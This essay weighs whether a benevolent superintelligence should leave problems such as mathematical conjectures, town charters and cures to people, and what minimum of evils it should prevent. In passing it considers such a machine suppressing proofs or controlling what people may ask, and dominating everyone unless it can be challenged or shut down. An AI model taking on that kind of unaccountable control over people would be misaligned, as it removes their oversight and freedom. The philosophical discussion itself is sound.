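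The only part the residents must do themselves, then, is agree on a charter. The superintelligence could draft ten charters and forecast the effects of each, and the town could debate them and adopt one, much as parliaments pass laws that officials have drafted. The decision would remain the town's as long as the debate was real. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* warns that if AI systems present goals as already ranked and ready to carry out, people may lose practice in asking what to pursue.

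MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also advise against leaving every problem to a superintelligence, but for other reasons. Some problems will arise before superintelligence exists. For instance, a small group might use weaker AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that might have undone the damage. Some chances to solve a problem will also disappear. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, because each would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power than a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it will have no reason to make that agreement.

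None of this depends on the value of people solving problems themselves, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are happy to leave drug discovery to future AI. They argue for acting before a superintelligence exists. If a benevolent one already existed and helped everybody, most of their reasons would no longer apply, but the town would still have reason to choose its own charter. One of their reasons would still partly apply, because people who remain in charge will need knowledge and judgement to make large decisions, and those take years to acquire.

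Civil war shows the limits of sorting problems by kind. Two communities can make peace only by agreeing to it, so under this rule the superintelligence would leave the war to them while they killed each other. It would surely be better to stop the shooting and let them negotiate the settlement. But the reason to stop the shooting is the urgency of people dying, which sorting by kind doesn't take into account.

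### When nothing depends on the answer

People often find a problem worth solving because the result matters. The commenter on Soares's post who would press the cancer button suspects that a theoretical problem is far more absorbing, and more rewarding to solve, when civilisation is at stake than when it is a trivial puzzle. If so, a superintelligence that cured every disease and fed everybody would also make many of the remaining problems feel trivial.

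Lederman writes that about once a week, the thought of a world in which nobody has a job leaves him frozen with dread. He thinks that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself, and that a world without such needs would lose it. But he denies that such a world would be worse overall. He says that most work is worse than its admirers remember, and that it is a strange narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero".

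He compares his dread to what he saw in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. People there once depended on chestnuts for food, and the dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried or ground into porridge. Young people no longer speak these dialects, which is a loss worth grieving. But he doesn't hear even the old people wish they could go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

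That is a good reply to anyone who would keep hunger and disease for the sake of meaning, but it doesn't show that the problems left over would be worth much. On Bradford's theory they could be, because a hard problem exercises the will just as much when nobody needs the answer. Hirji's theory is less reassuring. She describes a talented scientist who never fully realises her ability because a jealous colleague contaminates her samples, which stops her from finding the cure for a rare disease. If a superintelligence had already cured every disease, all medical scientists would be in her position. Hirji is more convincing about the two poets, so this objection should be taken seriously.

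A superintelligence can't easily preserve the stakes by holding back, either. If it let researchers race for a cure but promised to step in before any patient came to harm, the patients would be safe whatever the researchers did, and the researchers would know it. *Free to Optimize* points out that when people believe help is reliable, they lose the pressure to use their own strength. Yudkowsky rules out having the superintelligence lie about whether it would help. The commenter on Soares's post wonders about immersive simulations of the search for a cancer cure, but the players would either know that the patients weren't real, and so have nobody to save, or be deceived.

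The best reply is that suffering isn't the only thing that can be at stake. A novel can turn out badly, two friends can lose each other for good, and a town can choose a plan that its residents regret for decades. All of this could still happen after every disease was cured, as long as the superintelligence let the failures stand. Setiya makes a related point. He uses the term "existential value" for activities that do more than deal with problems, difficulties and needs (WBUR, 2025). If meeting needs were the only thing worth doing, there would be little point in living once people had met them all.

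The objection is therefore strongest against medicine, engineering and science pursued for its uses, and much weaker against friendship, art or self-government. Lederman would add to the second group projects that people set themselves, such as running a marathon, though these raise the question of whether games can replace real problems.

### A life's work

Some problems belong to both kinds. Ana, an imaginary biologist, has spent 30 years looking for a cure for a fatal muscle disease and is about ten years from finding it. A superintelligence could cure every patient today. Yudkowsky's remark about cancer implies that it should, and that Ana should be glad if she wanted a cure. She probably would be, but she would also lose the work she had built her life around.

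Ana would have lost part of it even if she had found the cure herself. As Setiya observes, a completed project can no longer give a person's life purpose, and she would have had no disease left to work on. The superintelligence takes from her the last ten years of the search and the discovery itself. On Hirji's theory that is a heavy loss, because she spent 30 years developing the ability to find this particular cure.

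The superintelligence might cure the patients and leave Ana to discover why the treatment works. This would suit her if she loves biology as well as the prospect of a cure. In *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya tells MIT News that most activities involve both a goal and a process, and that he will keep writing articles although the point is to be doing philosophy.

Money could be an obstacle. Karlan discusses AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which molecular biologists used to work out with great skill. He argues that the skill is still worth having, but universities paid for it because the predictions were useful, and they are unlikely to pay for it as a pastime. Ana's laboratory might likewise close soon after the disease disappeared, but a superintelligence that could cure the disease could presumably keep the laboratory open.

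Keeping her question important is harder. If an explanation of the treatment would help people with a related illness, withholding it would harm them. To avoid that harm, the superintelligence would have to cure them too, and then anyone else the explanation could help, until Ana's question had no medical use. She would still have a good scientific problem, but not the one she had spent 30 years on. Nothing in Bradford, Hirji or Lederman would restore that problem to her. The superintelligence should still cure the patients, because they have no duty to stay ill so that her work can matter.

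The verdict changes if waiting is harmless. Suppose the disease does no damage for 20 years after diagnosis, no patient has had it for more than five years, and Ana will finish next month. The superintelligence could tell the patients that they will certainly have a cure by then, and let her find it. Sorting by kind would instead have it act today, because the patients want a cure and don't care whose it is. That would keep Ana from finishing her life's work and gain the patients almost nothing. The rule goes wrong here, as it did in the civil war, because it doesn't account for how much harm waiting would do.

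## Mathematics in 2026 as a test case

The mathematicians in the examples so far are imaginary, but in 2026 real ones have had to say whether they want a machine to solve their problems. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, produced by a model it had begun training on 28 August. The problem concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. By 21 September the model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

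On 6 October, the company released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers solve 63 per cent of these problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed on 20 November.

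djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. At the 1 per cent a year that Hisano and Sornette estimated for work without AI, 100 conjectures would yield about one proof a year.

### What the declarations ask for

Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June, before most of these results. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose when they use AI, credit the people whose ideas the AI draws on and take responsibility for what they publish. It says that results should still go through peer review and that nobody should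 train AI on authors' work without their consent. It also calls on governments to regulate the AI industry and fund public computing, so that mathematicians need not depend on companies.

The passage closest to a call for restraint is advice on choosing tools. If a small or non-proprietary system can't do the job, mathematicians should consider whether keeping to the declaration's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". They would be choosing that delay for their own work, and the working group doesn't ask any company to leave a problem alone.

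Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a second declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted on 11 September. They object that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, when solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit for earlier work. The medallists also worry about students, for whom they often choose problems to develop particular skills, and about new ideas, which survive only if people take them up and teach them.

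The signatories want people to address these issues urgently but don't say how. Neither declaration asks companies or anyone else to leave problems unsolved, and the signatories accept that AI could speed up real mathematical study. They want results to come with understanding, credit and care for the people learning the subject.

A smaller group, the nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), has come closer to asking for restraint. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, and they set up this independent one instead. OpenAI was responding to the medallists' declaration, as Hairer (2026), a member of both groups, explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release their results and received more than 600 replies.

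*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. But it asks companies that already have significant results to release them as soon as possible, with readable proofs, the prompts that produced them and money to help people understand them. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October release included the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

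These requests are consistent, because a problem stays open for people if a company never tries it, but keeping the details secret after announcing a proof preserves very little. The mathematician David Bessis once announced his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and hoped that somebody younger would work out the details. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that he now thinks this was stupid, because claiming the result "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

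A restrained superintelligence that admitted to having a proof could discourage mathematicians in the same way, so it would do better not to look for one. It could then say truthfully that it didn't know the answer, although everybody would still know that it could probably find out.

### Refusing AI altogether

The Association for Human Mathematics began in September to protect mathematicians from "the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics, launch announcement, 2026). Members promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical texts (Association for Human Mathematics, *Members*). They can also join a caucus whose members use no AI in their research. By 21 October, 654 of the association's 1,008 members had joined it (Actu Alt Plus, *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI*, 2026).

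The association condemned OpenAI's October release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all his bizarre identities. The joke is fair because nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. But Ramanujan gave other mathematicians more to do, since he stated many of his identities without proof and they spent decades proving them.

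With that sentence, the association comes closer than the other groups to asking for reserved problems, but its commitments apply only to its members. Even if a thousand mathematicians gave up AI, other people could still use it to settle open conjectures.

Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* quotes Weinreich's still more sweeping call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Weinreich wants mathematics departments to adopt anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. The blogger asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that someone else proved with AI.

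If such papers can't cite AI results, their authors will have to work around a growing number of known theorems. If the papers can cite them, their authors will be building on mathematics they say they oppose. Go players have it easier because, as djbinder points out, they can keep competing with each other however strong the programs become, whereas in mathematics "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". A mathematician can still look for another proof without reading the first, but the question is already settled.

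### Running out of good problems

Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, thinks AI is using up good open problems. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog on 9 September, Tao describes them as "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and at risk of becoming scarce. He adds that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now prompt a huge AI effort that solves it before the original project has reached its full potential. Mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science.

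Mathematicians could run short of problems worth working on, though never of unproved statements. The medallists call famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses" because solving one used to be a sure sign of a new insight. Doctoral students need problems that are new but not too hard. AI systems are learning to solve exactly these problems, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

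Even without AI, someone who solves problems quickly can drive others out of a field. The article recounts how William Thurston, early in his career, proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left, and the subject died out. His example supports Tao's worry, but it also suggests that better explanations might have kept people in the field.

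The obvious reply to Tao is that solutions suggest new problems. AI may also become good at posing them, and Windows on Theory warns that anyone who hopes otherwise will be disappointed. New problems would then keep coming, but people might not have time to work on them, because the same AI could solve each one soon after posing it.

A restrained superintelligence could provide that time without giving up mathematics entirely. It might, for instance, avoid any problem that a student had taken up, and return to it if the student lost interest. This would deal with Tao's complaint about rumours, since sharing a promising idea would no longer put it at risk. The superintelligence could still work on the thousands of problems that nobody was trying to solve.

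### The mathematicians who welcome the help

Many mathematicians are pleased to have AI's help. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 of them at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July and found many optimistic about their own work. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had used ChatGPT to construct an example that would otherwise have been very hard to find, as part of a larger project. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a doctoral student, pays $200 a month for an AI that searches the literature, fills gaps in his proofs and reviews his drafts. He wants it to help with his own ideas rather than replace them.

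Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted at the congress that mathematicians would supply theories and ideas while AI worked out technical details, and that they would redefine which details counted as technical as AI improved. Seven weeks later, Deng signed the medallists' declaration. These positions are consistent, because someone can want an assistant and still object to how companies release proofs. But Deng's division of labour leaves people less and less to do if AI also becomes better at theories and ideas. Jacob Tsimerman, another of that year's medallists, expects this, and told the same interviewer that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

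*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematicians make progress by proving the items on a list of major problems. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience. Under the checklist model, Djbinder's count would seem to mean that a third of the work is done. Under the generative encounter model, solving every problem on today's list would not finish mathematics.

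Understanding AI also describes a similar reason for optimism from Daniel Litt. He imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any proof. He thinks a mathematician let loose there would be "unbelievably excited", would start by asking how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and would keep working until they understood the answer. Since November, mathematicians have been able to try this with the Riemann hypothesis.

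The guides matter a great deal to Litt's example. In a lecture at the July congress, Tao warned that mathematicians were very close to having a major result that is proved and verified but that no human can understand or explain. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and yet progress stalls, offering it as a story about what to avoid, not as a prediction.

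Windows on Theory is more confident that people can keep up, because they have always used abstraction to cope with complexity. Abstraction is how undergraduates can now learn in a course what took thousands of years to discover. The blogger also thinks that mathematicians who care about applications need to pay attention to what AI finds. Aaronson is sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October papers would find new uses for them.

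The most practical response so far may have come from 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving priority to training and funding students, changing what departments reward and forming lasting partnerships with industry. None of its seven top recommendations involves leaving problems for people to solve.

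### What could replace a lost problem?

Mathematicians disagree about what they lose when AI solves a problem, and each loss calls for a different response. Anyone who only wanted the answer has lost nothing. The medallists mainly fear losing understanding, and a superintelligence could help by explaining its proofs as well as Litt's guides do.

Others fear for their careers. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, doctoral student Kirwin Hampshire (2026) considers a future in which AI's proofs are elegant and clear, and people still study them, teach them and write their own for fun. Hampshire objects that "no one is going to pay for this", because universities pay mathematicians to prove theorems. A superintelligence might make society rich enough to pay them anyway. Mathematicians have also had other sources of income in the past. Windows on Theory mentions royal patrons and Pierre de Fermat's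 day job in law.

A salary probably wouldn't satisfy Hampshire, who says he is in "a profound spiritual crisis". Kasirzadeh thinks he fears that doing mathematics will become a quaint craft, with human mathematicians no longer needed to push the frontier. Only leaving some important problems unsolved, not money or good explanations, could restore their chance to be needed there.

The case for reserving conjectures therefore depends on how much mathematicians value finding proofs themselves, and the declarations give little sign that they value it more than having the answers. But the declarations may understate the feeling. Hampshire calls the Leiden declaration "a well-muffled scream". People drafting a declaration want wide support, and it is awkward to ask the world to wait for an answer so that a mathematician can have the satisfaction of finding it.

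Much of the anger is also about the AI companies, which are racing to solve the best-known problems to show off their models, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The Leiden working group adds that companies train AI on mathematicians' work and sell some of the resulting systems for purposes such as warfare and surveillance. A benevolent superintelligence would have nothing to advertise, could credit everyone whose ideas it used and could ask mathematicians what they wanted before it started. Someone who resents OpenAI's proof of a conjecture might be delighted to get the same proof from such a superintelligence.

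Mathematics is also an unusually easy place to practise restraint, because waiting for a proof seldom hurts anyone. A mathematician who would happily wait 50 years for a proof might not be willing to wait a week for a cancer drug. Aaronson knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, but other mathematical results can have immediate effects, such as weakening the encryption that protects private messages.

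### Holding back alone

A company that wanted to leave a conjecture for people to settle couldn't do so by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so if either had held back, mathematicians would still have had the other's proof. AGMAI can advise companies but can't control them. An agreement to leave a problem alone would have to include everyone with a capable enough model, because a single proof from any of them would settle the problem permanently.

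A superintelligence with no rivals would be in a stronger position, but it might still share the world with weaker AIs that could prove theorems. Suppose it reserved a conjecture for mathematicians and a student asked one of these AIs for a proof. If the superintelligence did nothing, the conjecture would soon be proved. To keep it open, the superintelligence would have to stop the student from asking or the other AI from answering, and perhaps suppress any proof that got out. It would then be controlling what people may ask and read to leave them something to discover.

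## A guaranteed minimum: agony, involuntary death, catastrophe and coercion

A superintelligence that used the urgency test might let three million people die of malaria so that everyone else could enjoy a human victory over the disease. One that sorted problems by kind might leave two communities to shoot each other until they made peace. A guaranteed minimum rules out both, because the superintelligence removes the evils on its list, however much some people would have valued removing them themselves, and leaves people only the problems above that minimum.

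In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Soares writes that a good future "probably" involves ending senseless death, ruinous punishments for lapses of judgement, and bad things that happen to good people for no reason. He doesn't define any of the three.

The last item, undeserved bad luck, is much too broad, because a superintelligence would have to manage almost everything to end it. It covers a good footballer who slips on wet grass in a final and a novelist whose book comes out on the day a war starts. The item on lapses of judgement is more precise, because it compares the size of the penalty with the size of the mistake. Under it, a teenager who dives into a shallow pool could still be bruised and frightened, but not paralysed for life.

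A commenter on the post suggests quickly solving every problem that people want solved, at least "above a certain threshold of importance". The usual candidates for problems above that threshold are agony, involuntary death, catastrophe and coercion.

### What people can agree to prevent

The main argument for a list of evils is that people who disagree about the good life can often agree on what to prevent. In *Utopia and Violence* (1948), the philosopher Karl Popper advised reformers to fight concrete miseries and leave happiness to private effort. He argued that miseries already exist and the people who suffer them can describe them to others, whereas people know ideal societies only from dreams, which they can proclaim but can't usefully discuss. In his view, someone determined to build an ideal society must therefore either win over or crush everyone who has a different dream.

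Popper also thought that utopian planners would need to be omniscient and omnipotent. A superintelligence might come close to that, which somewhat weakens this objection to building an ideal society. It doesn't affect the argument from disagreement, because Popper held that people can't use science to choose between two ends. However much a superintelligence knew, most people would still live in a society built around ends they don't share.

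Yudkowsky's 2004 rule that preventing something takes less agreement than steering people rests on a similar idea. Under that rule, a ban also needs more agreement the more of the future it would rule out. Banning torture would rule out a narrow range of possible futures and so needs relatively little agreement, while banning all discomfort would rule out most of them and need far more. The rule therefore favours a short list of bans.

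Yudkowsky demoted this rule within two days, so supporters of a guaranteed minimum can't claim that his design for the machine requires one. People could still choose to live under it. He also guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, and at that rate a list of four evils would contain about one mistake.

People also agree less about evils than Popper suggests. His examples are poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease. They don't include death from old age, and some people would now welcome the end of paid work. He admits that some people love violence and would find life without it shallow, and that nobody can prove them wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that death is usually bad, but people argue bitterly about assisted dying. The argument from agreement works best for the clearest cases of each evil and much less well for borderline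 ones.

It also gives less support to a machine that acts all at once. Popper wanted reformers to persuade people patiently. He also wanted them to change one institution at a time, check the results and adjust, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Ending all death overnight would be the largest social experiment in history. A superintelligence could follow his advice up to a point by curing one disease a day, but it couldn't justify taking decades while people were dying.

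### Agony

The definition of agony has two parts, being unable to attend to anything else and being willing to accept almost anything for relief. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Serious Stories* (2009) thinks the worst thing about pain is that nobody can tune it out. The commenter says people could learn to sleep in a ship's engine room but can't ignore a stubbed toe. A stubbed toe meets the first part of the definition for a few seconds, but not the second, because nobody would accept a serious loss to make it stop.

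Popper gave relieving suffering priority over increasing happiness. In his view, a suffering person makes a direct appeal for help, while someone who is doing well makes no similar appeal to become happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain, which would forbid letting some people suffer from malaria so that everyone else could be more satisfied.

The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld defends a similar priority in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). He compares an anaesthetic that spares a surgical patient agony with a drug that gives intense joy to someone already content. Vinding (2020) uses the same comparison in *Suffering and happiness* and concludes that the anaesthetic matters more, even if the joy drug has no drawbacks. Vinding adds that if the two mattered equally, it could be right to inflict extreme suffering on one person to make well-off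 people happier.

Mayerfeld also argues that the badness of suffering grows faster than its intensity. Suppose, for illustration, that badness rises with the square of intensity. One hour at ten on a ten-point scale would then be as bad as 100 hours at one, rather than the ten hours it would equal if badness were proportional to intensity. This is a good reason to deal with the worst pain first, but a guaranteed minimum also needs a threshold, and a steady rise in badness doesn't provide a natural one.

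In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky discusses the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, and proposes a smaller change that he calls the path of courage. People would still break their legs, and they would still feel the pain that warns them off a fire and the pain of losing a lover, but not the kind that "grinds down and destroys a mind".

One commenter objects that unless Yudkowsky defines his terms, all pain is tolerable or all of it is intolerable. Yudkowsky wonders whether the line between tolerable and intolerable pain would stay fixed. Children who had never heard of cancer or slavery might grow up to find heartbreak unbearable and abolish that too. In the extreme case, a speck of dust in the eye would feel like torture to people who had never felt anything worse. He guesses that it is possible to prevent this. Some people are born unable to feel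 pain, and he has never heard that they find a shortage of pleasure intolerable.

The definition of agony partly answers both worries because it depends on what sufferers can attend to and what they would give up for relief, which a superintelligence could check in any generation. If a speck of dust left people unable to think and ready to give up everything they owned, the superintelligence should remove it.

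Pain that people choose is harder to classify. A marathon runner at the 35th kilometre may think about little except her legs, and another commenter on *Serious Stories* points out that people spend a lot of money to suffer on Everest. Most of them aren't in agony by this definition. The runner, for example, won't even give up the race to end her pain.

The definition helps less with the bullet ant ritual of the Sateré-Mawé people in Brazil, in which young men wear gloves full of ants whose sting is extraordinarily painful. A commenter on *Get Out of Hell Free Necklace* wonders how far the cultural setting changes how people remember such pain and what it means to them. A man might be proud of the ordeal for the rest of his life and still have spent several hours in agony. A superintelligence that removed all agony would abolish the ritual against the wishes of the people who practise it.

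The superintelligence could instead guarantee relief to anyone in agony as soon as they asked for it. A young man who wanted to complete the ritual could choose not to ask. This would change the ordeal, because at present nobody can stop the venom's effects. But a marathon runner can stop whenever she likes, and few people think less of her marathon for that.

A way out also needs a rule for people who change their minds. Suppose a woman plans to give birth without an anaesthetic, tells the midwife to ignore any later request for one, and then begs for it. If this is her first child, she made the plan without knowing what the pain would be like. The superintelligence should give her the anaesthetic, because losing an experience she wanted is a smaller harm than hours of agony she is pleading to end. If she has given birth before and repeats the instruction, it deserves more weight.

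### Involuntary death

In his essay "Death" (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that even a painless death is bad for the person who dies, because it deprives them of the good things they would have had if they had lived. This loss is a misfortune even though the dead don't notice it, just as it is a misfortune for a man to be despised by his friends without knowing it. It is also still a loss even though everybody dies.

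Bernard Williams took a different view of living for ever in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), which discusses a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is 342, but an elixir has kept her at the age of 42. She has become bored and cold, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams accepts that death is usually an evil, because most people want things that give them a reason to stay alive, such as finishing a book or seeing a child grow up. But he thinks that anybody with a settled character would eventually run out of such desires. If they changed enough to acquire new ones, he doubts that the later person's life would be what the earlier one had hoped for.

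Most of this dispute disappears if the guarantee covers only involuntary death. Williams gives a reason not to make people live for ever, whereas a guaranteed minimum would only protect them from dying before they wanted to. Elina already had that protection, and she used it until she had had enough. Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years for an ageless life is about four times her age. If Williams is right, many people would choose to die long before then; otherwise, they would carry on. A superintelligence wouldn't have to know in advance who would choose to die.

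Today, most people die without ever deciding to. If ageing and disease no longer killed anyone, people who felt they had lived long enough would have to pick a day to die, and some might linger for decades because no day seemed right. A superintelligence could let them refuse treatment for ageing, so that they could choose to die eventually without having to choose when.

People who refuse treatment raise a harder problem, because many of them don't want to die. A patient who rejects a blood transfusion on religious grounds may badly want to live. A superintelligence could probably offer her a treatment without blood, but a man who rejects anything made by a machine would refuse that too.

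The example of Fred and the boxes helps separate two kinds of refusal. Suppose Fred turns down a medicine because he thinks it is poison. He wants to live but is wrong about the medicine, just as he wanted the diamond but was wrong about the box. John Stuart Mill would allow a passer-by to pull a man back from a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. By the same reasoning, the superintelligence could treat Fred if it had no time to convince him. But if Fred knows the medicine would work and still refuses it, he has chosen to accept death, even though he would rather live.

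Yudkowsky's paper doesn't quite support this conclusion. He thinks a human friend should let the matter rest if Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, because people guess one another's deeper wishes badly and interfere too readily. But he adds that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, and that a genie which warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it would be little better than a murderer. Respecting a refusal is different, because the genie does something that kills Fred, while the superintelligence leaves his body alone because he has told it to.

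Infants can't choose at all, and neither can people with advanced dementia who left no instructions. Yudkowsky worries that a six-month-old's wishes, worked out in isolation, might not include a wish to be rescued. The superintelligence would have to assume that people in both groups want to live, and it should treat a baby even if the parents refused treatment.

A superintelligence should end people's agony before asking them whether they want to die. People in agony would accept almost anything to end it, including death, so their consent to die is poor evidence of what they want.

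In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that he had never heard a really good argument, outside fairy tales, that death is good for people. He still wanted the AI to be able to discover that he was wrong.

### Catastrophe

Catastrophe is broader than existential risk because it includes the death of a large part of humanity as well as humanity's permanent ruin. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

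Catastrophe belongs on the list alongside involuntary death because it can happen without killing anyone. A plague that kills four billion people would already count as four billion involuntary deaths. But if a harmless-looking virus made everybody sterile and no one could reverse it, humanity would lose its future generations without anybody being in agony or dying any sooner.

Leaving catastrophe off the list would also be dangerous if a superintelligence gave suffering absolute priority. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler whose only aim was to reduce suffering should kill everyone painlessly. A commenter on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* observes that most people would call the painless death of all life on Earth a catastrophe, even though nobody would experience anything. A guaranteed minimum requires only that suffering have some priority.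 The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point by Point Critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* notes that many philosophers accept this without making suffering the only thing that counts.

The best reason for treating catastrophe separately is that people can't recover from it. Popper's method of reform relies on people making mistakes and learning from them, which they can't do if they are dead or have permanently lost the power to change course. A restrained superintelligence that lets people fail has the same reason to prevent catastrophe.

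Even so, a superintelligence couldn't treat every risk of catastrophe as equally unacceptable. Yudkowsky's 2001 book compares two plans. One carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. The other has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of exposing people to a 90 per cent risk, which makes its total risk 85.5 per cent. Someone who refuses to accept any risk may still prefer the second plan because it offers some hope of complete safety. A superintelligence could honestly promise the lowest risk it could achieve, but not zero risk, and even that might require intrusive surveillance.

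Some regional disasters kill many people but too small a share of humanity to meet the definition of a catastrophe. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, for example, killed roughly 230,000 people, or about 0.003 per cent of today's world population. The ban on involuntary death would still protect each potential victim of such a disaster.

A catastrophe matters even when everybody survives. Suppose a volcano is about to bury an island of 4,000 people who have their own language. The superintelligence could evacuate them, but they would scatter across three continents and their grandchildren would speak other languages. The islanders would lose almost everything they had in common, even though humanity as a whole would hardly be affected.

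Whether the islanders could recover is a better guide than how many of them there are. If they could move to another island together, the superintelligence could find them one and leave the rebuilding to them, but if the eruption would end their community for good, the superintelligence should stop it. The young people of Val Camonica, the Italian valley that Lederman describes, also lost their dialects, but they gave them up gradually while living better lives. A superintelligence that protected every dialect from such change would force the young to live like their grandparents.

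### Coercion

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a reason to remove coercion and limits how a superintelligence could do it. Under his harm principle, society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, never just for the adult's own good. A superintelligence that followed this principle could stop a man from beating his brother. It could also try to persuade him not to drink, but it couldn't lock up his alcohol.

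*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a machine of roughly this kind, which Yudkowsky called the Sysop after the person who runs a shared computer system. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned. The machine would go unnoticed until someone tried to turn that matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, and then the attempt would fail.

Yudkowsky had two reasons for wanting one such machine to cover everybody. If people kept creating separate superintelligences, each ruling its own territory, one of them would eventually attack the others. And if defences became too strong for anyone to break, a ruler could safely create and torture trillions of victims behind them. He treated both as predictions and said the case for the Sysop would fail if they proved false.

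Government is the hardest case for a ban on coercion. A town that taxes its residents or imprisons a thief forces people to do what they would otherwise refuse. If a superintelligence ended all coercion, residents could still discuss and adopt a charter, but the town could never enforce it.

Popper thought societies must distinguish clearly between attack and defence, and build institutions to do so. This distinction would let a town restrain a violent man, but it wouldn't justify a tax to repair the roads. Yudkowsky once held that nobody should touch anyone else, however slightly, without consent. By 2004 he had become unsure, partly because so much of human life consists of people affecting one another without permission.

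The superintelligence could remove slavery, violence and serious threats, and leave ordinary law to people as long as anyone could leave the town. A resident who hated the road tax would then have to pay it, persuade the others to repeal it or move away. This leaves people with real political decisions to make, but it makes the minimum more controversial, because they would have to agree on how harsh a punishment may be and on whether someone who can't bear to abandon her family is really free to leave.

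### A kind master for everybody

A superintelligence that can stop every act of coercion can also do almost anything else to anyone. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination, and argues that one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, without having to respect their interests, even if it never does so. A superintelligence that ended all human coercion might therefore dominate everyone, as a kind master still dominates a slave.

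Making the machine benevolent or keeping it out of sight doesn't help much. Pettit thinks kindness is not enough for freedom, and the Sysop's invisibility would only make its power easier to forget. The approval of extrapolated humanity doesn't help either, because a master who correctly predicts that his slaves would endorse his decisions is still their master.

The best reply starts from Pettit's own distinction between power and arbitrary power. In his view, a well-run state doesn't dominate its citizens, because they can control what it does. A superintelligence might also avoid dominating people if it published a short list of things it would prevent, could do nothing outside that list, and gave people a real way to challenge its decisions or shut it down. Everyone could then know the limits of its power without having to trust its character.

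*Free to Optimize* suggests that a superintelligence's power could be limited further if it gave people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand, and didn't meddle beyond that. Yudkowsky notes that people pray to gods, but nobody begs gravity to make an exception for their aeroplane. They learn how gravity works and use it. Gravity can kill people, but it can't dominate them, because it has no will they need to please.

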